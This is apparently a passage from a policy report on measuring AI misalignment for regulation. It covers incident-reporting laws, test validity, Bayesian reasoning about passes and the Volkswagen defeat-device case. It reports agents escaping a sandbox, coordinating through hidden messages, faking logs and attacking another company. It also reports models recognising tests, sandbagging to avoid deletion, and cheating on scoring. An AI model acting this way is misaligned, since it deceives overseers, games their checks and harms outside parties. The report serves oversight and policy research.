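| Misbehaviour rates | Partly; it takes full logs and a sound monitor | Partly; similar behaviour has appeared in internal use | No; training and prompts can lower the rate | For disclosure; a pass mark could encourage concealment |
| Research automation | Mostly through company records | No | No; the company does the counting | For notifying officials |
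| Risk models and expert probabilities | The reasoning, yes | No | No; it depends on who estimates and how | For setting priorities and asking questions |

The first two rows measure capability and are the strongest candidates for a trigger, because a company can't easily dispute whether a model finished a task. METR also focused its testing of GPT-5.6 Sol on capability, because it thinks models' lack of ability is the main limit on catastrophic loss of control today. It expects alignment to matter more as models improve, so the capability measures, though easier to use, would become less relevant.

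The validation column is the weakest, and better tests alone won't fix it. A horizon or a replication score is supposed to indicate how likely a model is to get out of control, and researchers can check that only by comparing scores with incidents. Until 2026 there were hardly any incidents to compare. Since then, agents have broken out of test environments and attacked outside companies, so researchers could begin to check whether these incidents involve the models with the longest horizons or the worst records of cheating. They would need scores and incidents for the same models, reported in the same way by every developer.

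## What do incident reports and counts record, and what do they leave out?

The reports that American states require won't give researchers records of that kind. California's law covers a short list of events, most of which become reportable only after a death or injury, and the state keeps the reports confidential. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, California officials said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold.

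### The legal definitions

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and only one of them, a model deceiving its developer, can be reportable before anyone is hurt.

Under the law, developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

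Illinois's SB 315 has almost the same list, but according to National Law Review, its 72-hour period begins when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. If engineers noticed strange activity on 1 May and finished investigating on 1 July, a developer in California could argue that it discovered the incident in July, but in Illinois the 72 hours might well have begun in May.

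New York's RAISE Act now follows California's list, but the version the legislature passed in June 2025 was broader. It covered a frontier model acting on its own without a user's request, the escape of its weights, and a critical failure of its controls. The event had to provide evidence of an increased risk of critical harm but did not have to injure anyone.

European law also defines incidents by their results. Under Article 3 of the AI Act, a serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

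- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This is much broader than California's list, but it has no counterpart to the deception clause, so it wouldn't cover a model that forged its logs but did no damage. The Code of Practice's reporting deadlines depend on the outcome. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which can include a cyberattack or a model copying out its own weights.

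### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how good its models were at hacking. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, and it ran them in an environment with no direct internet access. The models got out anyway and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data shared by developers, because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports, from OpenAI's account, that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

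Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. It found that the attackers had carried out more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own test until days later.

METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, then investigated. About 1,200 agents had found a message board where agents were leaving one another secret messages, and about 700 had joined the attack. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), published by the San Francisco news site Mission Local, reported that agents had also faked parts of their own activity logs. METR thought the agents were trying mainly to learn how the scoring worked, and less to steal the answers.

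OpenAI limited what the investigators could examine. They studied 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to assess its safeguards or how well it had responded. That autumn, METR's Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

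### Did OpenAI have to report it?

The table applies SB 53 to the attack.

| Rule in SB 53 | What it requires | What happened | Does it apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | KQED and Mission Local give no training totals | Unclear |
| Access to weights | Death or bodily injury | No reported deaths or injuries | No |
| Catastrophic harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Nothing close to this | No |
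| Loss of control | Death or bodily injury | Agents escaped their test environment, but no reports of injury followed | No |
| Deception of the developer | Not in a test designed to provoke it; a materially greater risk of catastrophe | Agents hid messages and faked logs during a test of hacking | Arguable |

The deception clause is the hardest to rule out. The statute excludes only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so a lawyer could argue that the faked logs were outside the exclusion. Press accounts described a broader exclusion. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local described reportable incidents as ones that happen outside an evaluation.

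The lawyer would still have to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Hundreds of agents had cooperated on a cyberattack without human supervision, and the legal definition of catastrophic risk includes such attacks. But the damage was far below $1 billion, and the victim itself stopped the attack.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Mission Local's article doesn't make clear whether he meant the harm thresholds or the compute threshold. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, said in December that a state review had attributed the gap to the compute threshold. He may have meant *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report that *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced in November.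 If so, the report's recommendations suggest a broader cause, since Jefferson Public Radio's list of them includes wider incident reporting but no change to the compute threshold.

The compute threshold can't be the only reason OpenAI had no duty to report the attack. If California had set the threshold at 10^25 and the models had exceeded it, OpenAI would still have had no duty to report under the loss-of-control clause, because the attack injured nobody. If the legislature had instead dropped the injury requirement and kept the threshold at 10^26, a model trained with less compute could have attacked Hugging Face without triggering any duty to report. To be sure of covering a similar attack in future, California would have to change both rules.

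California's yearly review of its definitions can recommend a new compute threshold but doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident. The California Department of Technology stopped accepting public comments for the first review at the start of June, weeks before the attack.

New York's and Illinois's laws weren't yet in force, and they would have had the same gap because they share California's list. The original RAISE Act would probably have covered the attack if the models exceeded its compute threshold. Senator Wiener told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered it too, because that bill had several triggers.

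The European rules cover an attack like this better. The EU's compute threshold is a tenth as high, so GPT-5.6 Sol very probably exceeds it. OpenAI has also signed the Code, which lists cyberattacks among reportable breaches. It is less clear whether the reporting duty covers a test inside OpenAI's laboratory that also involved an unreleased model.

A developer can still be liable without a duty to report. California's Attorney General sued OpenAI over its agents' attacks in November. But a lawsuit depends on somebody learning about the attack. California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, as KQED points out, but no similar rule requires the developer of an AI that did the hacking to tell the public.

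### Proposals to widen the definition

In August, OpenAI called for California to amend SB 53, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The company wanted the law to require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another company's security and compromise its confidential information. The word "could" means failed attempts would also be covered. But the proposal is limited to harm to outsiders. It would not cover an agent that took over part of OpenAI's own network and went no further, though OpenAI separately asked for stronger protections against models circumventing internal security.

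The November report recommends making any loss of control reportable, whether or not it hurt anyone, and cutting most deadlines from 15 days to two, according to Rob Wiblin in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. Wiblin, a podcast host, supports the plan, which the legislature has not yet enacted.

The drafters will have to decide what counts as losing control. A swarm of agents attacking another company clearly does, but it's less clear whether a coding agent that ignores an instruction and deletes a file should. If such cases count, officials may receive thousands of reports a week. A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The governor's advisers had warned in 2025 that broad criteria in other fields had buried useful reports among trivial ones.

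A wider definition would help officials more than the public. Developers file their reports confidentially through the state's cybersecurity centre. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* describes the emergency office's yearly summary for the governor and legislature as anonymised and aggregated. The California Legislature also barred the office from including information that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The law covers only a handful of large developers, so once officials have removed everything that could identify a company, the summary may contain little more than a count of incidents.

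Even that number could be hard to interpret. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If she is right, a summary with no incidents might only mean that companies had not reported them.

### Public counts

People outside government mostly rely on two collections of incidents. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, takes submissions, mostly news articles, and its editors group articles about the same event. It counts events in which an AI system allegedly contributed to harm or nearly did. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, has a monitor that uses software to find and group news articles from around the world. It separates incidents, in which an AI system led to harm, from hazards, in which one plausibly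 could have.

Stanford University's 2025 AI Index counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56 per cent more than in 2023. The OECD's automated count is many times higher. Neither count shows how dangerous AI systems have become, because neither includes the number of occasions on which something could have gone wrong.

The rough product from the first section, n × r × s (opportunities, attempt rate and success rate), helps to explain the problem. A public count also depends on d, the share of successes that somebody notices and publishes:

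recorded incidents = n × r × s × d

Suppose agents do 250 million relevant tasks in a year and attempt something harmful once in a million tasks. If a fifth of the attempts succeed and the press learns of a fifth of the successes, there are 250 attempts, 50 successes and 10 reported incidents. If the count rises to 40 the next year, customers may have given agents four times as much work, agents may be four times as likely to attempt harm, their attempts may succeed four times as often, or the press may be learning of 80 per cent of successes instead of 20. Only the second explanation means that the models have become more misaligned, and the last is an improvement in reporting.

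Developers could provide two figures that a public database can't. They know how many tasks their agents perform, which would give the denominator, and they could estimate d by staging harmful acts and checking how many their monitors catch.

Press coverage also determines what the databases contain. Reporters write about famous companies, strange stories and victims who speak up. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to an incident the company had not disclosed, in which agents hijacked a German website in May. A count in August would have missed it. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) noted that by then OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their agents had broken into outside companies. When the story first broke in July, KQED pointed out that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others didn't show that nothing had happened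 there. Meta later disclosed incidents of its own.

The unit of counting is also arbitrary. The Hugging Face attack could count as one incident if counted by victim, several if counted by model, or about 700 if counted by agent. The governor's announcement refers to "dozens" of recent incidents in which models escaped tests and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, but gives no method of counting. Editors can change a database's total by redefining a category or by treating a series of deepfake scams as one campaign.

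The databases are still useful as collections of cases, where a researcher can look up how earlier failures happened or find a kind of harm that nobody had thought to test for. But many of the entries concern deepfakes, fraud, chatbot errors and vehicle crashes, so a rise in the total may have nothing to do with misalignment.

### Near misses

In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach the crew that crashed.

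The US aviation regulator, the FAA, responded by funding the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the space agency NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report mistakes and close calls, and NASA removes their names. The FAA generally won't penalise someone for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days, though this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. NASA has received more than two million reports.

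This system mainly records events that caused no harm. NASA warns users not to infer how common a problem is from the number of reports about it, because reporting is voluntary. The reports are useful for their descriptions, which can reveal a confusing chart or a badly designed runway sign before anyone dies.

In 2025, California's advisers proposed a public registry of AI incidents modeled on those in aviation and pharmaceuticals, according to the law firm Farella Braun + Martel. SB 53 requires incident reports but leaves out most near misses. In one near miss in April 2026, an Anthropic researcher challenged an early version of the Mythos model to break out of an isolated system and send a message. KQED reports that the model succeeded and then went further, finding its own way to the wider internet. Anthropic disclosed this voluntarily. No rule required it to warn other developers, whose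 tests might have had similar weaknesses.

Two features of aviation reporting are hard to copy in AI. Pilots who report a mistake usually have a personal reason to want the danger fixed, and anonymity protects them from their employers. In AI, the legal duty to report falls on the company, which may fear lawsuits and bad publicity. California could offer protection from penalties in return for prompt reports, but forgiving an attack on another company would be hard to justify. Following aviation's example, the state could protect reports about escapes that a developer contained on its own network, and leave attacks on outsiders to the courts.

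Pilots also make few enough serious mistakes for people to read about each one, whereas AI agents may break small rules many thousands of times a day. A near-miss reporting system for AI would therefore need a filter, such as including only events in which an agent defeated at least one safeguard that the developer relied on. This filter would have included the escape from OpenAI's test environment, even if no agent had then attacked anyone.

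### What an incident can show about misalignment

OpenAI's hacking test was a capability test, so a high score would have shown that its models could break into systems. The escape was evidence of what the models did when an unauthorised route to their goal became available, which the score didn't measure. No one had instructed them to leave the test environment or attack another company.

Incidents can also expose failures that nobody thought to include in a test, such as the agents' cooperation. A developer that tests one agent at a time won't learn what happens when hundreds of them can read one another's messages. Tests of a model also can't show how long its developer takes to notice that something has gone wrong. In this incident, Hugging Face stopped the attack days before OpenAI connected it to its own test.

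About 700 of the 1,200 agents that found the message board joined the attack, but that 58 per cent is a poor measure of the models' propensity to do so. The agents could read one another's messages, so they weren't 1,200 independent trials, and one persuasive message may have led many of them to join. OpenAI had also switched off its safety filters and told the models to hack, so the same proportion wouldn't apply to an office assistant. The 500 or so agents that didn't join may be just as informative. If investigators found that some had recognised the attack as forbidden, developers could study what made those agents different.

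An incident report can't be more reliable about a model's aims than the evidence behind it. OpenAI's first account emphasised the agents' search for answers, while METR emphasised their curiosity about the scoring. Both relied on records that the agents had partly falsified. A full report would need a description of the damage, the training history, the instructions and the monitors' records. The investigators agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards, which excluded much of this information.

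### A harm that might happen only once

Aviation regulators can learn from accident counts because there are enough accidents to reveal a trend, and society survives them and can correct the causes. Counting works much less well for a loss of control over AI that might kill thousands of people or be irreversible.

A few years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence that the risk is low. By the formula in the section on testing, if the years are independent, three without a catastrophe give an upper bound on the yearly risk of 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or about 63 per cent. Ten such years would lower the bound only to about 26 per cent, and the models will have changed many times in that period. Each bound is the highest yearly risk that the record does not rule out, not an estimate of the risk.

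Counts of smaller incidents may not help either, because minor and major accidents can have different causes. In March 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. An independent panel later found that BP had mistaken falling personal injury rates for a sign that its industrial processes were safe. A company can prevent falls and cuts while neglecting the equipment that prevents explosions. Likewise, an AI developer could reduce the number of files its agents delete by mistake without reducing the chance that a capable agent deliberately evades its monitors.

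The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes better use of near misses by estimating how likely each event at a power plant was to lead to reactor core damage, given the safeguards that had already failed. It classes an event as a precursor if that probability was at least one in a million. An event therefore counts for more when fewer working safeguards remained.

The previous section's four-step example, with a 1 in 10 chance at each step, shows what this would mean for AI. If an AI tried to escape and its monitors missed the attempt, only two steps would remain: setting up a lasting copy and keeping it running. The incident would therefore have had a 1 in 100 chance of completing all four steps, and it would carry as much weight as ten incidents in which the monitors caught the attempt.

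Nuclear analysts can estimate the remaining steps from equipment records, but estimates for AI would again depend on experts who disagree. The method would at least require a developer to report which safeguards failed and which still worked. Neither SB 53's list of incidents nor a public count provides that information.

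## What does passing the required tests prove?

Most models reach the public without any reportable incident, so officials usually have to judge a model by its test results. Passing a test is good evidence of safety only if a dangerous model would probably have failed it. Developers can easily measure how often sound models pass, but not how often misaligned ones do, because nobody has a collection of models known to be misaligned.

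### How much a pass is worth

Suppose officials believe that 10 per cent of the models they will see are misaligned. The table shows how 1,000 such models would do on a weak test, which 80 per cent of misaligned models pass, and a strong test, which 5 per cent of them pass. In both cases, 95 per cent of sound models pass.

| | Weak test | Strong test |
|---|---|---|
| Sound models that pass, out of 900 | 855 | 855 |
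| Misaligned models that pass, out of 100 | 80 | 5 |
| Chance that a model that passed is misaligned | 8.6% | 0.6% |
| Chance that a model that failed is misaligned | 31% | 68% |

Passing the weak test barely changes the original estimate of 10 per cent. Sound models do equally well on both tests, so their scores don't help an official tell a weak test from a strong one.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result in terms of odds:

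odds after a pass = odds before × (share of misaligned models that pass ÷ share of sound models that pass)

The multiplier is about 0.84 for the weak test and 0.053 for the strong one. A model would have to pass about 17 independent weak tests to provide as much reassurance as passing one strong test. If a misaligned model would pass all the weak tests for the same reason, the later passes add almost no reassurance.

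People who start with different beliefs will end up with different ones. Someone who thought half of all models were misaligned would still put the chance that a model is misaligned at 46 per cent after it passed the weak test. The multiplier doesn't depend on anyone's starting belief, so it is worth estimating. Evaluators can train models to have a particular fault and count how many a test catches, although a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

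### Looking in the wrong place

An April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o sycophantic, or prone to flattery, and led it to fuel users' anger and encourage impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's standard tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests tracked sycophancy. OpenAI overrode the testers' doubts, finished the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

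A test that ignores sycophancy passes flattering and candid models at the same rate, so the multiplier is 1 and a pass doesn't change the odds. The trial with users may even have been misleading. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and later concluded that such ratings can favour agreeable answers. If people like flattery, a flattering model is more likely to do well in a trial, so doing well is slight evidence that a model flatters.

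OpenAI had tests for deception and invented facts, but it used them more to track progress than to block a release. The tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. The standard public benchmarks have a similar gap, with almost no questions about loss of control. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* quotes OpenAI's statement of 3 December 2026 that models face "far more situations than we can ever test".

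Testers can also look for the right ability but miss it simply because their budget allows too few attempts. Suppose a model can complete a dangerous step in 2 per cent of its attempts. If testers allow 11 independent attempts, they have about an 80 per cent chance of seeing no success. With 150, the chance falls to about 5 per cent.

OpenAI's guidance on third-party evaluations lists other ways a result can mislead. A model can look less capable than it is if it refuses the task, underperforms on purpose or is given a broken task. It can look more capable than it is if it saw the answers in training or exploited a flaw in the scoring. An official who sees only the final score can't tell whether any of this happened.

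### Models that recognise the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the share of test samples in which OpenAI's o3 wrote that it might be in a test rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent during part of one training run. That part of the run aimed to improve general ability, so the increase was a by-product. The researchers also varied how strongly models believed they were being tested, and found that models took fewer covert actions when that belief was stronger.

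Several reports in 2026 found evaluation awareness rising further, although they measured different things. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites UK AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, includes Apollo's results and OpenAI's own. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the forum writer cheema (2026), discusses Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2.

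| Model | What evaluators counted | Result | Earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Tests it correctly identified as tests | 80% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Interactions in which it disclosed this | 2.3% | 11% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's samples in which its written reasoning mentioned a test | 41.1% | 27.7% (GPT-5.5) |
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulated coding tasks in which its reasoning mentioned a test | 9.6% | 2.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
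| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Audit transcripts in which internal signs of awareness were linked to a choice | 43% | 36% (Opus 5.5) |

Opus 4.6 recognised most of its tests but rarely mentioned that it had, so evaluators who counted only written mentions would have missed most of its awareness. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models also developed evaluation awareness, going from almost none to nearly the American level within months.

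A strong test is weaker if misaligned models can recognise it. Suppose 5 per cent of misaligned models pass when they don't recognise the test, and all of them pass when they do. If a fifth of misaligned models recognise it, 24 per cent of them pass, and the chance that a model that passed is misaligned rises from 0.6 to 2.7 per cent. If half recognise it, that chance is 5.8 per cent.

Some evaluators have accepted that they can learn little from such results. Apollo had three days to test GPT-6 Astra, and at the model's highest reasoning setting it found verbal signs that the model was aware of being tested in 50.6 per cent of samples. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. Anthropic withheld its full results from one set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because it didn't trust them to represent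 real behaviour, according to a system card passage quoted by the software developer Willison (2025).

#### Does awareness make models look better?

Recognising a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a safety test and in similar real use. The test measured whether an agent respects a warning or restriction it meets while working. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

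Much of the gap seems to come from what the models thought the test was for. Those that guessed correctly succeeded in 61.3 per cent of attempts. Those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material succeeded in only 22.8 per cent, perhaps because they treated a genuine warning as a trick. Hsu and Arnesen then found in an experiment that telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but that its success rate rose substantially when they told it the right purpose and fell substantially when they told it a wrong one.

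The study matched test cases with real ones only approximately, and six models from one company are a small sample. Still, it gives good reason not to assume that awareness of being tested always hides misbehaviour. A model may also behave worse because it thinks the situation isn't real. UK AISI found that Astra attacked outside targets in some simulated hacking exercises, but couldn't tell how much the model's suspicion that they were simulated had influenced its behaviour.

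Other evidence, however, suggests that some models behave better when they think they are being tested. In the Opus 4.6 system card, which Ivanov quotes, Anthropic reported that suppressing one internal signal of test awareness led to a moderate increase in misaligned behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a programming task telling Claude models that they were in a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 7 per cent of runs, down from 34 per cent. The older Fable 5.1 hardly changed, going from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice did the work in a couple of days, used one environment and called the result very tentative.

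Mythos 5.2's 43 per cent is hard to use, because an official can't correct for an error without knowing its direction. As cheema points out, Anthropic reported how often awareness affected a choice but gave almost no estimate of whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

Companies have started to look for evidence that doesn't depend on fooling the model. Zvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic found the model said more often that it was being tested. In response, Anthropic released the model to its own staff as a pilot and used test environments that it believed the model could not distinguish from real use. It kept its rating of the alignment risk at "very low". Zvi read this as Anthropic realising that the ordinary tests were mostly useless. Pilot use is better evidence in one respect, because the tasks are real, but the model may still know that it is being used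 inside the company that made it.

### Low scores on purpose

Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, undermines the main advantage of capability tests, which is that a failure is reassuring whatever the model's aims. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform in evaluations without detection when told to. This shows that the model can sandbag, but not that it would do so unasked. IAPS describes a case closer to unprompted sandbagging, in which a model worked out the right answers and deliberately submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself.

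A low score therefore has at least two explanations, that the model is unable to do the task or that it is unwilling to. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluators who see only a model's actions would struggle to tell these apart. Evaluators rely heavily on the model's written reasoning, and Astra's reasoning revealed less about misbehaviour than that of earlier models.

Under the European Code and the state laws, extra safeguards generally apply only when a model scores high on capability tests. A model that deliberately underperforms would therefore reduce its developer's duties without the developer knowing. Even without deception by the model, a developer could fail to press for a better score because a low one suits it. Bengio and colleagues say that one of the most urgent research priorities is evaluations that work even when a model knows it is being tested. They also describe behaviour that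 undermines control as a major challenge to safety testing in practice.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Car regulators faced a similar problem in the 2010s. The United States limited new cars' emissions of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Officials enforced the limit with a laboratory test in which a car on rollers followed a fixed pattern of speeds that every manufacturer knew in advance.

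In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars on American roads. European diesels emitted far more on the road than in the laboratory, and the group expected American ones to be cleaner because the rules were strict. The engineers put portable instruments in three cars and drove one of them between Los Angeles and Seattle. A Volkswagen Jetta and a Volkswagen Passat, which had both passed in the laboratory, emitted 15 to 35 times and 5 to 20 times the legal limit on the road, while a BMW mostly stayed within it.

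Volkswagen had installed software that used signals such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure to detect when a car was being tested, and ran the pollution controls fully only then. California's regulator and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) questioned the company for more than a year. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a supposed fix, but new measurements showed that they still exceeded the limit. It admitted the cheating in September 2015, after the regulators refused to approve its models for the next year. The software was in about 11 million cars worldwide. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties.

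The certificate was no evidence that these cars were clean, because clean and dirty diesels both passed. That gives a multiplier of about 1, and repeating the laboratory test would not have helped. The engineers found the problem by measuring the same quantity in ordinary driving, although they hadn't set out to catch anyone.

European regulators responded by adding a road test with portable instruments, starting in 2017. At first they allowed cars to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, because real driving varies and manufacturers had resisted a stricter figure. They accepted a looser limit in exchange for a test that was harder to recognise.

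American law had banned such "defeat devices" for decades, and in 1998 the EPA penalised several makers of truck engines for similar software. The ban gave officials grounds to punish Volkswagen once they knew about its software. The AI laws in California, New York and Illinois have no equivalent rule against a model that behaves well only in tests. A company that knew of such behaviour and still cited the test results as proof of safety might break the laws' bans on misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

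Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to cheat emissions tests, and investigators could find the code and the people responsible. A model could learn to behave differently in tests without any engineer intending it. Its developer might be as unaware of this as the regulator, and might have no line of code to remove.

### What a certificate certifies

Passing a required test can count for more in law than it does as evidence. The EU's AI Act gives a "presumption of conformity" to providers that comply with a harmonised standard, a technical standard written by European standards bodies at the Commission's request. Authorities must then treat the provider as meeting the legal duties that the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Until such a standard exists, providers may rely on the Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance.

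The arrangement works well for products such as lifts, because engineers know how lifts fail and can test for it. For misalignment, it could leave an official to prove that a model is dangerous while the company holds most of the evidence. The presumption covers only what the standard covers, so a standard that left out propensities would give a company no presumption about them.

Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, by auditors with expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflict of interest, according to National Law Review. The auditors must assess the company's internal controls and whether it substantially complies with the Act, which includes following its own safety framework. The company must publish a summary and a redacted version of the report.

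Suppose one developer promises to hold back any model that succeeds in at least 5 per cent of simulated escapes, and another sets its limit at 60 per cent. Each releases a model that succeeds in 40 per cent. The first developer fails its audit and may face a fine, while the second passes, although the models are equally capable of escape. A developer may also change its framework if it discloses and justifies a material change within 30 days. Passing the audit is good evidence that a company does what it says, which outsiders couldn't check before. An official who took it as evidence that the model is safe would have the false sense of security that Newsom feared from compute thresholds.

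#### Safety scores that follow capability

Even a real improvement in a safety score may show only that a model has become more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave that name to presenting capability gains as progress on safety. For each of dozens of chat models, they combined results on tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, then checked how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability.

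Two benchmarks that researchers used to measure alignment with human preferences correlated closely with capability. The correlations were 78.7 per cent for MT-Bench, which scores conversations, and 62.1 per cent for Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. Ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 per cent on average. Training compute predicted the two alignment scores about as well as capability did. A company could therefore raise both scores by training a larger model, without any work on safety.

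Ren and colleagues found that scores on some safety benchmarks did not follow capability, and that intuition was a poor guide to which ones. They also noted that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good, and a high one doesn't make it worthless, since a more capable model may cause fewer accidents. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, and few people would now call a vote on which answer is better a test of misalignment.

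The charge has nevertheless spread into policy. In *We have no science of safe AI*, Janků, Reddel and colleagues argue that safetywashing makes it hard to assess how much real progress developers have made on safety.

### What the tests still catch

In the arithmetic at the start, failing even the weak test raises the chance that a model is misaligned from 10 per cent to 31, so a test that can't clear a model can still justify a closer look. Many failures are not subtle. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that when UK AISI tested five leading models for cheating on hacking tasks, all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked.

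Tests can also distinguish between models. The security company Gray Swan measured how often models exploit flaws in scoring instead of doing the task. The rates ranged from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*. Evaluation awareness may make the lowest rates look better than they should, but it can't easily explain the highest, since a model that cheats in most of its tests isn't hiding that it cheats.

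Developers have used such failures to improve their models. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test that put a tempting but unauthorised target beside very difficult hacking problems. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4 per cent of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none. OpenAI said that it hadn't trained Astra on this kind of trap. Six days after publishing the result, the company expanded the warning in its report that seeing no failures doesn't show that a model is reliable in other settings.

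In a second comparison, closer to everyday use, OpenAI replayed 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff with simulated tools and counted serious misbehaviour. Astra received 34 serious flags and GPT-5.6 Sol 73. The replays were fairly realistic, since an AI judge mistook them for the originals 42.6 per cent of the time, where 50 would mean it couldn't tell them apart. But the monitor judged misbehaviour from the models' written reasoning, and Astra's reasoning revealed less, so its lower count could partly reflect misbehaviour the monitor missed.

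Better evidence would link test scores to behaviour in use. OpenAI reported that doing better on the tests it had built from its long-running model's failures led to safer behaviour in production. Defenders of testing need results like this, but OpenAI gave no figures, and the tests covered faults its staff had already seen.

There is less evidence that required tests deter carelessness, because the laws are new. Bengio and colleagues say that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. If so, requiring ordinary checks could prevent real harm even if it did nothing about a model that hides its aims. OpenAI now requires its most capable models to pass alignment tests before staff can use them, but it adopted the rule after its agents attacked another company, and no law required it.

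Repeated tests also leave a record that outsiders can examine. Evaluators could see awareness rising only because they had published comparable figures for earlier models. When OpenAI changed some of its alignment tests in September, it published Astra's results on the new versions too, so that later models could be compared with it. Anthropic defensibly withheld the Haiku 4.5 results, since readers might have trusted them too much, but this left a gap in the record.

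## Which threat models gain and which lose when risk must be measurable?

Evaluators can argue about whether a hacking test understates what a model can do, but for some dangers nobody has written a test. A legislator who acts only on measured risks therefore favors some threat models over others, perhaps without meaning to. A threat model is an account of who or what causes a harm, by what steps and under what conditions.

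### Five things that make a threat easy to administer

If officials want dangers that they can count from a distance and defend to critics, as Scott and Porter argued, a threat model should do well in law when it has:

- a named actor, meaning a person or company that the law can give orders to or punish;
- a bounded task, which testers can set up, run and finish;
- experts who can score the task and would mostly agree on the result;
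- an agency that already owns the problem and has staff and legal powers;
- a harm that officials can date, so that they can investigate it and count the next one.

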